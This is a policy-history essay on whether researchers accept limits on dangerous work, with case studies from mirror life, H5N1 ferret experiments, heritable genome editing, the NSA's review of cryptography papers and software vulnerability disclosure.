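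The September 2026 meeting in Singapore did not settle the question. Its co-hosts write that scientists have no consensus on how far back to draw a red line, because the same technologies lead to both the useful molecules and a mirror bacterium. They suggest watching more closely as researchers combine these technologies, instead of relying on one boundary. Work on the individual technologies continues. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports that George Church, one of the 38 scientists, pointed to two recent advances: SpudCell, and his own laboratory's change to how cells assemble proteins, which allows the proteins to include non-standard building blocks.

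### Why the restraint has held so far

Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, gives the simplest explanation in BBC Science Focus. Mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, so researchers can give them up and keep nearly everything of value by working with mirror molecules, which are not very dangerous. Few technologies have benefits and dangers that are so easy to separate, and even here Oehm expects trouble over the intermediate steps. He says some possible lines "are being eroded right now".

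Adamala's own explanation, in the same exchange in Issues in Science and Technology, depends more on who took part in the discussions. She had been studying the chemistry of mirror cells and had no training in ecology or medicine, but she also happened to do biosafety work, so colleagues included her in the early discussions of the danger. She concludes that scientific self-regulation worked in this case but needed luck. The warning came from people who had wanted to build mirror cells, which made it hard to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders. They also briefed governments and funders before publishing, and Glass says they were trying not to "blindside anybody".

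The field also had most of the features that Parson thinks make a research risk easy to control, such as a small number of laboratories, expensive work and public funders who could refuse to pay for it. These explanations are all plausible, but we can't tell from mirror life alone which of them matter, because it combined trusted proposers, willing funders and researchers who had little to give up.

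### Acceptance or postponed conflict

The table compares how people first reacted to each limit with how they reacted once following it cost researchers more.

| | Recombinant DNA | 14-day limit | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settledness | Technique about a year old, in few laboratories | Embryo research new; no cultures near 14 days | A few funded projects; nothing routine |
| Cost at first | Some experiments delayed by months | None | A few projects abandoned |
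| Proposer | Leading users of the technique | A government committee | 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build it |
| First reaction | Compliance; some dissent at Asilomar | Scientists accepted it; opponents of all embryo research did not | Wide agreement on organisms; dispute over precursors |
| Reaction once it cost more | Lobbying against laws; at least one breach | Calls to move the limit; both 2016 teams obeyed it | Not yet known |
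| Outcome | Rules relaxed from the end of 1978 | Still law in Britain; ISSCR softened its position in 2021 | American funding ban; no binding global rule |

The embryo limit is the clearest evidence that agreeing to a limit before it restricts anyone can postpone a conflict. Objections were rare while researchers could not grow embryos long enough to reach the limit, and they came within days of the first experiments that approached it. But the early agreement seems to have helped. Researchers had three decades to build their work around the limit, and when it began to matter, they argued about it openly while continuing to obey it. If British scientists had first asked for a 14-day limit in 2016, after laboratories had got used to growing embryos for three weeks, they would probably have found it much harder to get agreement.

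Mirror life allows a different kind of comparison, because scientists in a single field are considering several limits at once. The field's age and the state of the evidence are the same for every limit, yet scientists accept the limit on making mirror organisms, which almost nobody needs to cross, and dispute the one on making mirror ribosomes, which some laboratories have been trying to do for years. This supports the view that resistance depends more on what researchers would have to give up than on the age of the field. Danger could also have a separate effect, since a ribosome can't infect anyone on its own, and people may object to that limit just because they see less reason for it.

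Recombinant DNA fits less well. Supporters of the 1974 pause did give something up, and they kept to it anyway. The later trouble came from at least three sources: more burdensome rules, weaker evidence of danger, and local and national politicians who wanted more control than scientists had expected. A researcher who lobbied Congress in 1977 might have been defending the original norm against much stricter rules, so it would be a mistake to count all of that lobbying as delayed resistance to Berg's letter.

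In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines that a conflict over mirror bacteria might begin with a future drug company promising that its mirror life is completely safe and asking everyone to trust its containment. Such a company would be a much fairer test of the 2024 agreement than the signatures are, because it would have investors, patients waiting for its drugs, and scientists whose careers depended on the outcome.

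Researchers could learn something without waiting for that company. They could ask people who have endorsed the limit to record now what evidence would change their minds, and which steps they would refuse to take even if a rival took them. Szilard's later memory of his own letter suggests that people don't reliably remember how firm they once were. Funders could also propose a more demanding limit while the field is still young, such as five years without work on mirror ribosomes, and compare the answers of laboratories that want such a ribosome with those of laboratories that don't. If acting early reduces resistance by itself, even the laboratories with something to lose should mostly agree. If they refuse about as often as researchers who have to give up an established practice, resistance depends more on what researchers would have to give up than on how early the limit is proposed.

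Better evidence about the danger would also help, because without it nobody can tell whether scientists who drop the limit have changed their minds about the risk or broken a promise. Dropping it would be sensible if mirror bacteria turn out to be harmless, but if scientists drop it because the bacteria have become profitable, the 2024 agreement will have postponed a conflict. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for experiments on how immune systems and antibiotics deal with mirror molecules, none of which requires building a mirror organism. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, Kleinman concluded that the immune system recognises mirror peptides poorly, but a reviewer pointed out that the ordinary peptides in the experiment hadn't produced a measurable response either. A useful test has to start with an ordinary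 peptide that the immune system does attack, and then try its mirror image.

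## Do alarming results make limits easier to agree? Influenza research and heritable genome editing

Scientists agreed not to grow human embryos past 14 days, or to make mirror organisms, before anyone could do either. In influenza research and heritable genome editing, most of the debate began after someone had done the experiments that caused alarm. In 2011 two teams reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited.

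Both announcements were trigger events, which make a risk visible to a whole community at once. This might reduce resistance to a limit, because people find it harder to call a danger speculative after a demonstration. But an alarming result comes from work that someone has already done, so it tends to arrive when researchers have grants, staff and papers to defend.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had fallen ill with it, but it did not spread from person to person. Virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. With NIH funding, Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each studied this in ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Murdock and Koepsell (2014) report in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*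 that when Fouchier's result became public, he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The United States had no rule ready when the flu experiments became news. Its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had proposed one in June 2007 for research whose results others could misuse. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the proposal had still not received an official response by the time of the news, more than four years later.

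Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that in December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither journal should print the details needed to repeat the work. The government passed this request to both journals on 20 December, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), but nobody could legally force them to comply. There was also no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

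The authors and editors agreed, with conditions. The editors wanted the government to find a way to share the missing details with people who needed them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier and Kawaoka had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, the board's chair. The researchers did not concede that the work was too dangerous. Their letter, which The Independent quotes, refers to "a perceived fear" that the viruses might escape.

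The attempt to withhold details failed within months. A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva reached a consensus for full publication. In March 2012 the board considered revised papers and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. By then its members had seen clarifications from the authors and some non-public data.

At the end of that month, the government adopted a policy for reviewing dangerous research before funding it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes this as a revival of the board's 2007 recommendation. The recommendation had made no progress for nearly five years, and the government acted on it about three months after the board's first verdict on the flu papers.

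The researchers extended their 60-day pause to a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions should resume the work because it was essential for pandemic preparedness. The signatories ended the pause in January 2013. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reports that laboratories with American funding still had to wait for a decision from Washington, while others could restart. Murdock and Koepsell relate that Fouchier continued with money from the European Union and said that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore".

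### Rival groups and a second pause

In 2014 the leading American government laboratories disclosed a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax samples that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved making a virus more dangerous. But Epstein reports that they led the government to pause funding that October for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

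By then the scientists had formed opposing groups. In July the Cambridge Working Group asked researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". The group added that nobody could accurately weigh the risks and benefits of such research, because its results were so often unexpected. In August, Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee the work.

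The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, ended its funding pause in December 2017 by adopting a new review process. Officials outside the funding agency would examine any proposed work that was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. They would consider, among other things, whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, to avoid creating a threat that would otherwise never exist. Some researchers objected to the phrase "reasonably anticipated", arguing that if they knew how an experiment would turn out, they would not need to run it. Epstein answers that any rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on predictions about it.

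Only four proposals went through this review in seven years. Reviewers approved two with changes, allowed one to go ahead without its riskiest parts, and rejected one. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work went unreviewed. The second could be a quiet form of backlash, but only if researchers knew the rule applied to them, which the survey didn't establish.

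### From review to prohibition

The COVID-19 pandemic made the dispute much larger. The pandemic began in Wuhan, where a research institute had used NIH money to modify bat coronaviruses, and Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other about whether the NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research there. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the special review.

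In May 2024 the government issued a broader review policy that was due to take effect a year later. It dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein finds hard to explain. In May 2025 President Trump ordered funders to suspend or review work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and to prepare stricter rules.

The result was the July 2026 policy that also bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. It replaces the 2024 policy and prohibits funding for seven kinds of research, on any pathogen, if the work could seriously harm society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that borderline projects may still get money after an independent review. Institutions must check all their life-science research, and those that break the rules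 can lose federal support for up to five years. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance.

Some people who had wanted tighter rules were uneasy about these. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, accused the government of trying to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

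Wain-Hobson welcomed the prohibition in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and noted that it covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) asks agencies to define the forbidden category with objective criteria, which would address part of Lipsitch's complaint.

As with recombinant DNA, the limits became much stricter over time, so this history does not show rising resistance to a single norm. A virologist could support the voluntary pause of 2012 and oppose the prohibition of 2026 without having changed her mind.

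### Restraint before the births

The idea that scientists should not make inherited changes to people is much older than the tools for doing it well. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, trace how an NIH committee dealt with the idea of such changes from the mid-1980s, when it wrote guidelines for putting DNA into patients. CRISPR, a cheap and simple technique for changing DNA, made inherited changes a practical prospect, and researchers had used it on monkey embryos by 2014.

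In March 2015, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015) asked scientists to "strongly discourage" attempts to use gene editing to make babies, while laboratory research continued. Its 18 authors included Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, and George Church, who had both co-founded a company that was turning gene editing into treatments. They probably gave up little by supporting the proposal, because it didn't restrict treatments that change a patient's blood or liver cells, which don't affect the patient's descendants.

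An international summit in Washington that December reached a similar position. The organisers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), said clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the purpose. Researchers could edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy. The organisers wanted to revisit the question regularly as science and opinion changed.

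Opinion on heritable editing changed quickly, and the norm against it was weakening before anyone was known to have broken it. KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) reports that in February 2017 the American academies said trials might become permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council, which observed that the default was shifting from treating heritable editing as impermissible until scientists determined the risks to treating it as permissible if they did.

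### The births and the word "moratorium"

He Jiankui made his announcement in November 2018, the same month as a second summit in Hong Kong. He had tried to make the twins resistant to HIV. The summit's organisers responded within days. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) calls the procedure irresponsible and lists its faults, including a weak medical reason, a badly designed protocol and secrecy. But it also says that it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In 2019 He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence.

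In March 2019, Lander, Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed a firmer limit in *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*. They asked governments to pledge not to allow clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow it if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and had broad support at home.

Several leading scientists objected, and *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019) sets out their reasons. David Baltimore, who had chaired both summits, agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified. But he had called a ban "draconian", and he accused the proposers of turning the issue into one of semantics. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought national laws already amounted to a ban and feared that the word "moratorium" could make legitimate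 research lose funding. Eric Lander, one of the proposers, found the argument over the word boring. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University preferred to investigate the births thoroughly and punish those responsible.

Others thought the proposal too weak. Doudna had called for restraint in 2015, but in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes* she said that the time for a moratorium had passed and that she wanted international requirements with penalties for breaking them. In the same article, Church pointed out that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than the voluntary scheme.

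The lists of signatories suggest how much the word "moratorium" mattered. Of the 18 authors who asked for restraint in March 2015, only Paul Berg signed the 2019 call for a moratorium. Four of the 12 organisers of the 2015 summit signed it. Some of the others may not have received an invitation, so a missing signature doesn't prove opposition. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium News Roundup* notes that Baltimore denied having any fundamental difference with Lander. Still, people who had readily agreed to call clinical use irresponsible did not unite behind the word "moratorium", even after the births.

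### The ten-year proposal

Three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also recommends strengthening laws and denying money, academic rewards and equipment to researchers who go ahead anyway. BioNews's *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force.

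The three groups reaffirmed their position that November in response to news that companies wanted to edit embryos. They warned in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) that such ventures could damage public trust in all genetic medicine. Their members sell or study treatments that don't make heritable changes, so the limit protects their existing business.

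New results then made the technique look more promising. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that two teams had edited human embryos with base editing, a more precise method that changes single letters of DNA. Amander Clark, a biologist at UCLA who was not involved, said that six years earlier she had considered gene editing in embryos a non-starter, but that this work made it a possibility again. In August, *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) restated the case for waiting ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions.

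About 70 countries still prohibit heritable editing, but the rules are not settled in every country. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) describes the consultation that began with a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026.

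### What the alarms changed

| | Influenza | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|
| Settledness | An established line of work in a few laboratories; full publication was customary | Embryo editing under way in laboratories; births known from one researcher only |
| Cost of compliance | Delayed papers and projects, later lost grants | Little for most researchers; more for new companies |
| Proposer | An advisory board, then the flu researchers themselves, then the government | Leading gene-editing scientists, then professional and industry groups |
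| Reaction | Temporary compliance, then open division over whether the work should happen | Near-unanimous condemnation of the births, then division over a moratorium |
| Outcome | Full publication in 2012; funding ban in 2026 | Bans in about 70 countries; no binding global rule |

In the flu case, alarm affected the government much more than the researchers. It reduced official resistance to limits, and each major tightening of the rules followed an alarming event, even when, as in 2014, the event had little to do with the research in question. The researchers who did the work agreed to pause it but never accepted that it was too dangerous. The alarm also split the field, and two years later the disagreement between these researchers and other scientists was more organised than before.

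The births divided gene-editing scientists less deeply than the influenza experiments divided influenza researchers. Scientists in the 2019 gene-editing debate mostly agreed that nobody should make edited babies yet, but disagreed about wording and penalties. The two groups in influenza research disagreed about whether the experiments were worth doing. Most scientists still accepted the gene-editing norm's core claim, and that norm has held up better, as the comparison of six international norms would suggest, although national laws have also helped.

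### Grants and laboratories already committed

Earlier commitments to the influenza research probably explain much of this difference. Fouchier's department had been considering such experiments since 1997, and the NIH had chosen it for a pandemic-preparedness network. When the advisory board asked for details to be removed from the papers, the experiments were finished and the papers had been submitted to journals. Withholding the details would have taken credit from researchers who had done the work their funder paid for. Murdock and Koepsell argue that the NIH could have avoided some of the trouble by examining the possible outcomes before it funded the research. Scientists who accept limits on publication when they take a grant have less reason to feel cheated later.

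Hardly any laboratory depended on making edited babies in 2018. Researchers could continue editing embryos for study, and companies could continue developing treatments for patients. O'Neill worried that a moratorium might affect funding for this other work.

But researchers' commitments can't fully explain their positions. The flu researchers voluntarily gave up a year of experiments, perhaps because they expected a stricter rule if they refused. Many members of the Cambridge Working Group may have had no such experiments to lose, but that doesn't mean either group's arguments were insincere. Someone who has spent years preparing for a pandemic may work on dangerous viruses, and defend that work, because she believes it is essential.

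### Did the 2015 statement make condemnation easier?

People who favour early norms can reply that the gene-editing community had one. The 2015 summit had already called clinical use irresponsible, so in 2018 the organisers could say at once that He Jiankui had failed to conform with international norms. Five of the 14 people on the 2018 committee had also served on the 2015 committee. The flu community had no comparable agreement because the government had not answered the 2007 proposal. People therefore had to work out a rule while two finished papers awaited publication.

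The argument is reasonable, but the condemnation had other sources besides the 2015 statement. Many countries already had laws against heritable editing, and concern about it went back decades. The organisers also listed faults, such as secrecy and poor protection of research subjects, that would have drawn criticism in any medical experiment.

The norm also had less effect in private than in public. At least half a dozen scientists knew that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos, or had already done so, and kept it confidential at his request. Doudna said it was not clear that he had expected such severe consequences. A *Nature* editorial suggested giving scientists a way to flag dangerous research. That might have helped more than stronger wording, because someone could have raised the alarm before the births.

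BioNews's *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes a critic who doubted that a moratorium would have stopped a man who was already acting secretly against a clear consensus. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) are similarly sceptical of moratoria and of national and international law. They propose that scientists, clinicians and others in the field develop a consensus that can change with the evidence, and back it with existing indirect means of control. The 2015 statement came close to that approach, but its weakness was that colleagues who learned of a breach did not report it.

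### How to separate alarm from lateness

Neither case shows what would have happened if researchers had been equally committed but nothing alarming had occurred. The 2014 accidents are useful because they were mostly unrelated to research that enhances viruses. Virologists had about the same grants and equipment in August as in May, so a change in their views over the summer would be due to the alarm rather than to growing entrenchment. Surveys from both months would have been the best evidence of such a change. Without them, historians could compare what the same scientists wrote or told officials before and after the accidents.

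Alarm can make a limit easier to agree in a field as a whole while widening the gap between people with and without something to lose. Suppose that in May, 70 per cent of virologists with affected grants opposed a funding pause, compared with 40 per cent of those without, and that by August alarm had reduced these figures to 65 and 20 per cent. Opposition would have fallen in both groups, but the gap between them would have grown from 30 points to 45. A public split like the one in 2014 could have come from such a change, so it doesn't prove that the alarm failed to persuade anyone.

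Heritable editing may provide a different test. If a company announces edited babies in a few years, the alarm will resemble that of 2018, but investors, employees and perhaps waiting parents will already be committed to the practice. Weaker condemnation would suggest that limits are harder to agree later, even after an equally dramatic event. The editing may also be safer by then, which could itself weaken condemnation, so anyone making the comparison should ask scientists to judge both the new method and He Jiankui's.

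It would also help to study responses to a late proposal that did not follow an accident. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft biosafety policy to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which are almost fifty years old. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) attributes the change to the evolving nature of science, and proposes to cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk work. The comment period closed on 19 October. If laboratories that gain duties object much more than those that lose some, with no recent alarm to influence either, that would suggest they object to the added burden. If both object about equally, they may dislike changing a routine.

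## Does resistance fade as a field matures? Cryptography and software vulnerabilities

Virologists became more divided over limits as the years passed. Parson's account of pollution controls would suggest the opposite, since supporters of those controls often lose at first and win later. Two publication norms in computing are old enough to check whether resistance among researchers ever fades in this way. Around 1980, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked academic cryptographers to show it their papers before publication. Since the late 1980s, people who find security flaws in software have argued about how long to keep those flaws secret.

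### The warning letter of 1977

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material, but still regarded the technique as classified.

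In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing encryption research might break arms export laws. Journalists at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982).

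Hellman had already tried to prevent a conflict by asking the agency which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but warned Hellman that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. The lawyer also advised him to present his two graduate students' papers for them, because Stanford could more easily justify defending a professor. The students still wanted to speak, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman gave the talks, and the government took no action.

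Other official pressure failed too. The Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. After protests, it withdrew the order within a few months. In May 1978 an internal Justice Department memorandum concluded that using the arms rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their ideas was unconstitutional. Pierce (1984) points out in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the memorandum was not binding.

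### Voluntary review

Inman first sought a new law, which an internal NSA history calls "dead on arrival", and then turned to persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education convened nine people, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed.

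In January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, including three members appointed by the President's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part or follow the agency's advice. Complying with this provisional norm might take an author little more than mailing an extra copy of the manuscript.

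Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought it too hard to separate basic research from knowledge about particular code systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. According to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, he advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An advisory panel to the National Science Foundation (NSF) also called the scheme unnecessary and likely to harm research. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's request without endorsing it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society in computer science, encouraged authors to comply but did not check whether they had.

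Accounts conflict about what happened next. Pierce writes that the scheme had failed, and repeats the journalist James Bamford's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that the NSA had seen by 1982. The field produced fewer than 100 a year, so the agency must have seen at least 23 per cent of them, even if the scheme had run for two full years by then. Some of these papers may be weak evidence of the scheme's appeal, because MIT already routinely sent the NSA its cryptography research. The NSA had concerns about only two papers, and resolved them with the authors.

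ACM (1994) found that the two-year experiment was still running after fourteen years, that the NSA had made few requests, and that researchers' fears had eased, with no lasting chill on research. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) gives the same account, but it relies on the ACM report. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be right if the NSA left its invitation open after most authors had stopped responding.

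### A young field or an unwelcome proposer

Academic cryptography was young, but its members came from mathematics and engineering, where open publication was already routine, so the NSA's proposal was late by the definition used here. The researchers' main objections were also about control. MIT was willing to send its papers to the agency, but it objected to a condition in an NSF grant that would have required researchers to hold back potentially sensitive results for up to sixty days while the government reviewed them. The two sides negotiated new wording, and the NSF then funded Ronald Rivest, co-inventor of RSA, the first widely used public-key system.

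Another of RSA's inventors, Leonard Adleman, protested when the NSA offered to fund his work in place of the NSF. He feared that the NSA would classify his results.

The NSA also had trouble explaining the danger, because any detailed explanation might reveal which codes it could break. Cryptographers largely had to take the agency's word for it, whereas the physicists who withheld papers on fission in 1940 understood for themselves what a chain reaction might do. Pierce describes earlier American attempts at voluntary censorship that suggest such detail matters. In the First World War, a broad scheme for the press largely failed because the information appeared in publications that had not joined. In the Second World War, a narrow code listed the kinds of military information to withhold, and compliance was generally good. The wars differed in other ways too, but a request is easier to follow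 when it specifies what to leave out.

If anything, the field's youth made the scheme more practical, because only a few dozen people worked on cryptography and most knew one another. The NSA was already worried that it would miss a "blockbuster" paper as more researchers joined, and by Inman's account the field's growth eventually undid the scheme.

Cryptographers did not become more welcoming to this kind of proposal as their field matured. In 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave the keys with two federal agencies so that police with legal authority could listen. Almost all the written comments opposed it. The comparison is only rough, because Clipper was a product standard and would have affected far more people than a review of papers. But by then the field had been publishing openly for more than fifteen years, and much of the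 criticism was still about the NSA's role.

Resistance to the review itself did fade, most likely because authors learned how little the NSA would ask of them, much as drivers and voters think better of a policy after it takes effect. Both sides later had doubts about the original dispute. Inman found that foreign governments adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, and said he would now want researchers to make it available quickly. Hellman came to regret following his ego instead of trying to work out what was right.

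### From private lists to full disclosure

When someone finds a security flaw, the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) needs time to fix it. Customers are exposed in the meantime and may not know it. Attackers can use the details if the finder publishes them, but the vendor may do nothing if the finder keeps quiet.

In 1989 security specialists began discussing flaws on Zardoz, a private mailing list. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* says that cautious members only hinted at what they had found. Others complained that the list was useless without details, while some feared that details would leak. During the 1990s many people moved to open lists such as Bugtraq, where they practised full disclosure, which meant publishing everything to everyone at once.

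Supporters thought full disclosure was the only way to make people act. In *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, McClure and Scambray (2000) argue that a manager is more likely to pay for security after seeing his own cracked password than after hearing a general warning. They complain that a small faction of the industry wanted to outlaw full disclosure, which they compare to holding a knife company liable for every misuse of its knives. In a talk that year, the security researcher Marcus Ranum urged colleagues to keep flaws secret instead.

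Meanwhile, some researchers had begun to set limits on how they disclosed flaws. In 1999 a group called the Nomad Mobile Research Centre promised vendors a month's notice of the most serious flaws, and a week to respond in other cases. In 2000 a researcher who called himself rain forest puppy wrote RFPolicy after vendors complained that finders never gave them a chance. It gave vendors five working days to reply. A vendor that replied and stayed in touch could take longer to fix the flaw, but one that didn't reply could expect the flaw to be made public.

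### Microsoft's campaign and the draft of 2002

Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's software in 2001. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. That October, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, published the essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He argued that "an administrator doesn't need to know how a vulnerability works" to protect a system against it. Microsoft then recruited large security firms into a consortium whose members agreed to report flaws in its products only to Microsoft and to say nothing about them for 30 days.

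Morgenstern, Parker and Hardy (2002), in *It's Time to be Responsible*, called this arrangement a "big black hole". The three ran a small security company and objected that Microsoft alone would decide when, or whether, to fix a flaw. They said Microsoft had kept a flaw in Windows XP secret for almost two months, although customers could have protected themselves with firewalls. They were nearly as critical of researchers who published immediately, many of whom they thought wanted credit for being first. They proposed that a finder should tell the vendor first and go public if the vendor did nothing, but without releasing a program that exploits the flaw. They also suggested that vendors might one day pay for reports.

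In February 2002, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed similar rules in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. They soon withdrew it, after members objected that the organisation's role was to write technical protocols, not rules of conduct. In July, Morgenstern and Parker (2002), in *The Realities of Disclosure*, lamented that the draft had been "only tepidly received", which they attributed to a lack of consensus and to communities that hardly spoke to one another. They still urged researchers to follow its principles, but conceded that responsible disclosure works only if everyone takes part. That year, supporters of open publication started a mailing list called Full Disclosure.

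The draft came thirteen years after the arguments on Zardoz, but the community still had no standard practice. Some people published vulnerabilities at once, and others told only the vendor. The proposal was early in that sense, so its poor reception counts somewhat against the view that early proposals meet less resistance. The evidence is weak, though, because the authors had chosen an unsuitable organisation and many researchers were already angry with Microsoft.

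### What made coordinated disclosure acceptable

Coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after an agreed delay, later became the usual practice in much of the industry. In 2019, OpenAI borrowed vocabulary from this practice to explain why it was holding back its language model GPT-2.

Money was part of the reason. In 2005 the Zero Day Initiative began buying flaws from researchers and passing them to vendors. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a flaw for $50,000 without knowing whether that was a fair price, and in 2009 he and two colleagues campaigned under the slogan "No More Free Bugs". Many vendors now pay people who report flaws to them, through programs called bug bounties. Szilard had suggested a similar incentive, extra salary for physicists who kept quiet.

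Private reporting also used to be legally risky, because it gave the researcher's name to a company that might sue. Cisco took legal action against the researcher Mike Lynn in 2005 over a talk about its routers. In 2008 three MIT students met Boston's transit authority to discuss flaws in its tickets, and the authority obtained a court order to stop their talk. Vendors that offer bounties have good reason to promise not to sue, since few people would report to them otherwise. In 2022, when most large vendors had already accepted coordinated disclosure, the US Justice Department first told prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith.

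Vendors also compromised on publication. In 2010 Microsoft renamed its preferred practice from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure, since the old name implied that other researchers were irresponsible. It also accepted that people who find flaws should publish limited warnings when a vendor doesn't respond. In 2014 an international standard set out how vendors should receive reports and tell customers about fixes. Automatic updates helped too, because a fix protects people only once it is installed.

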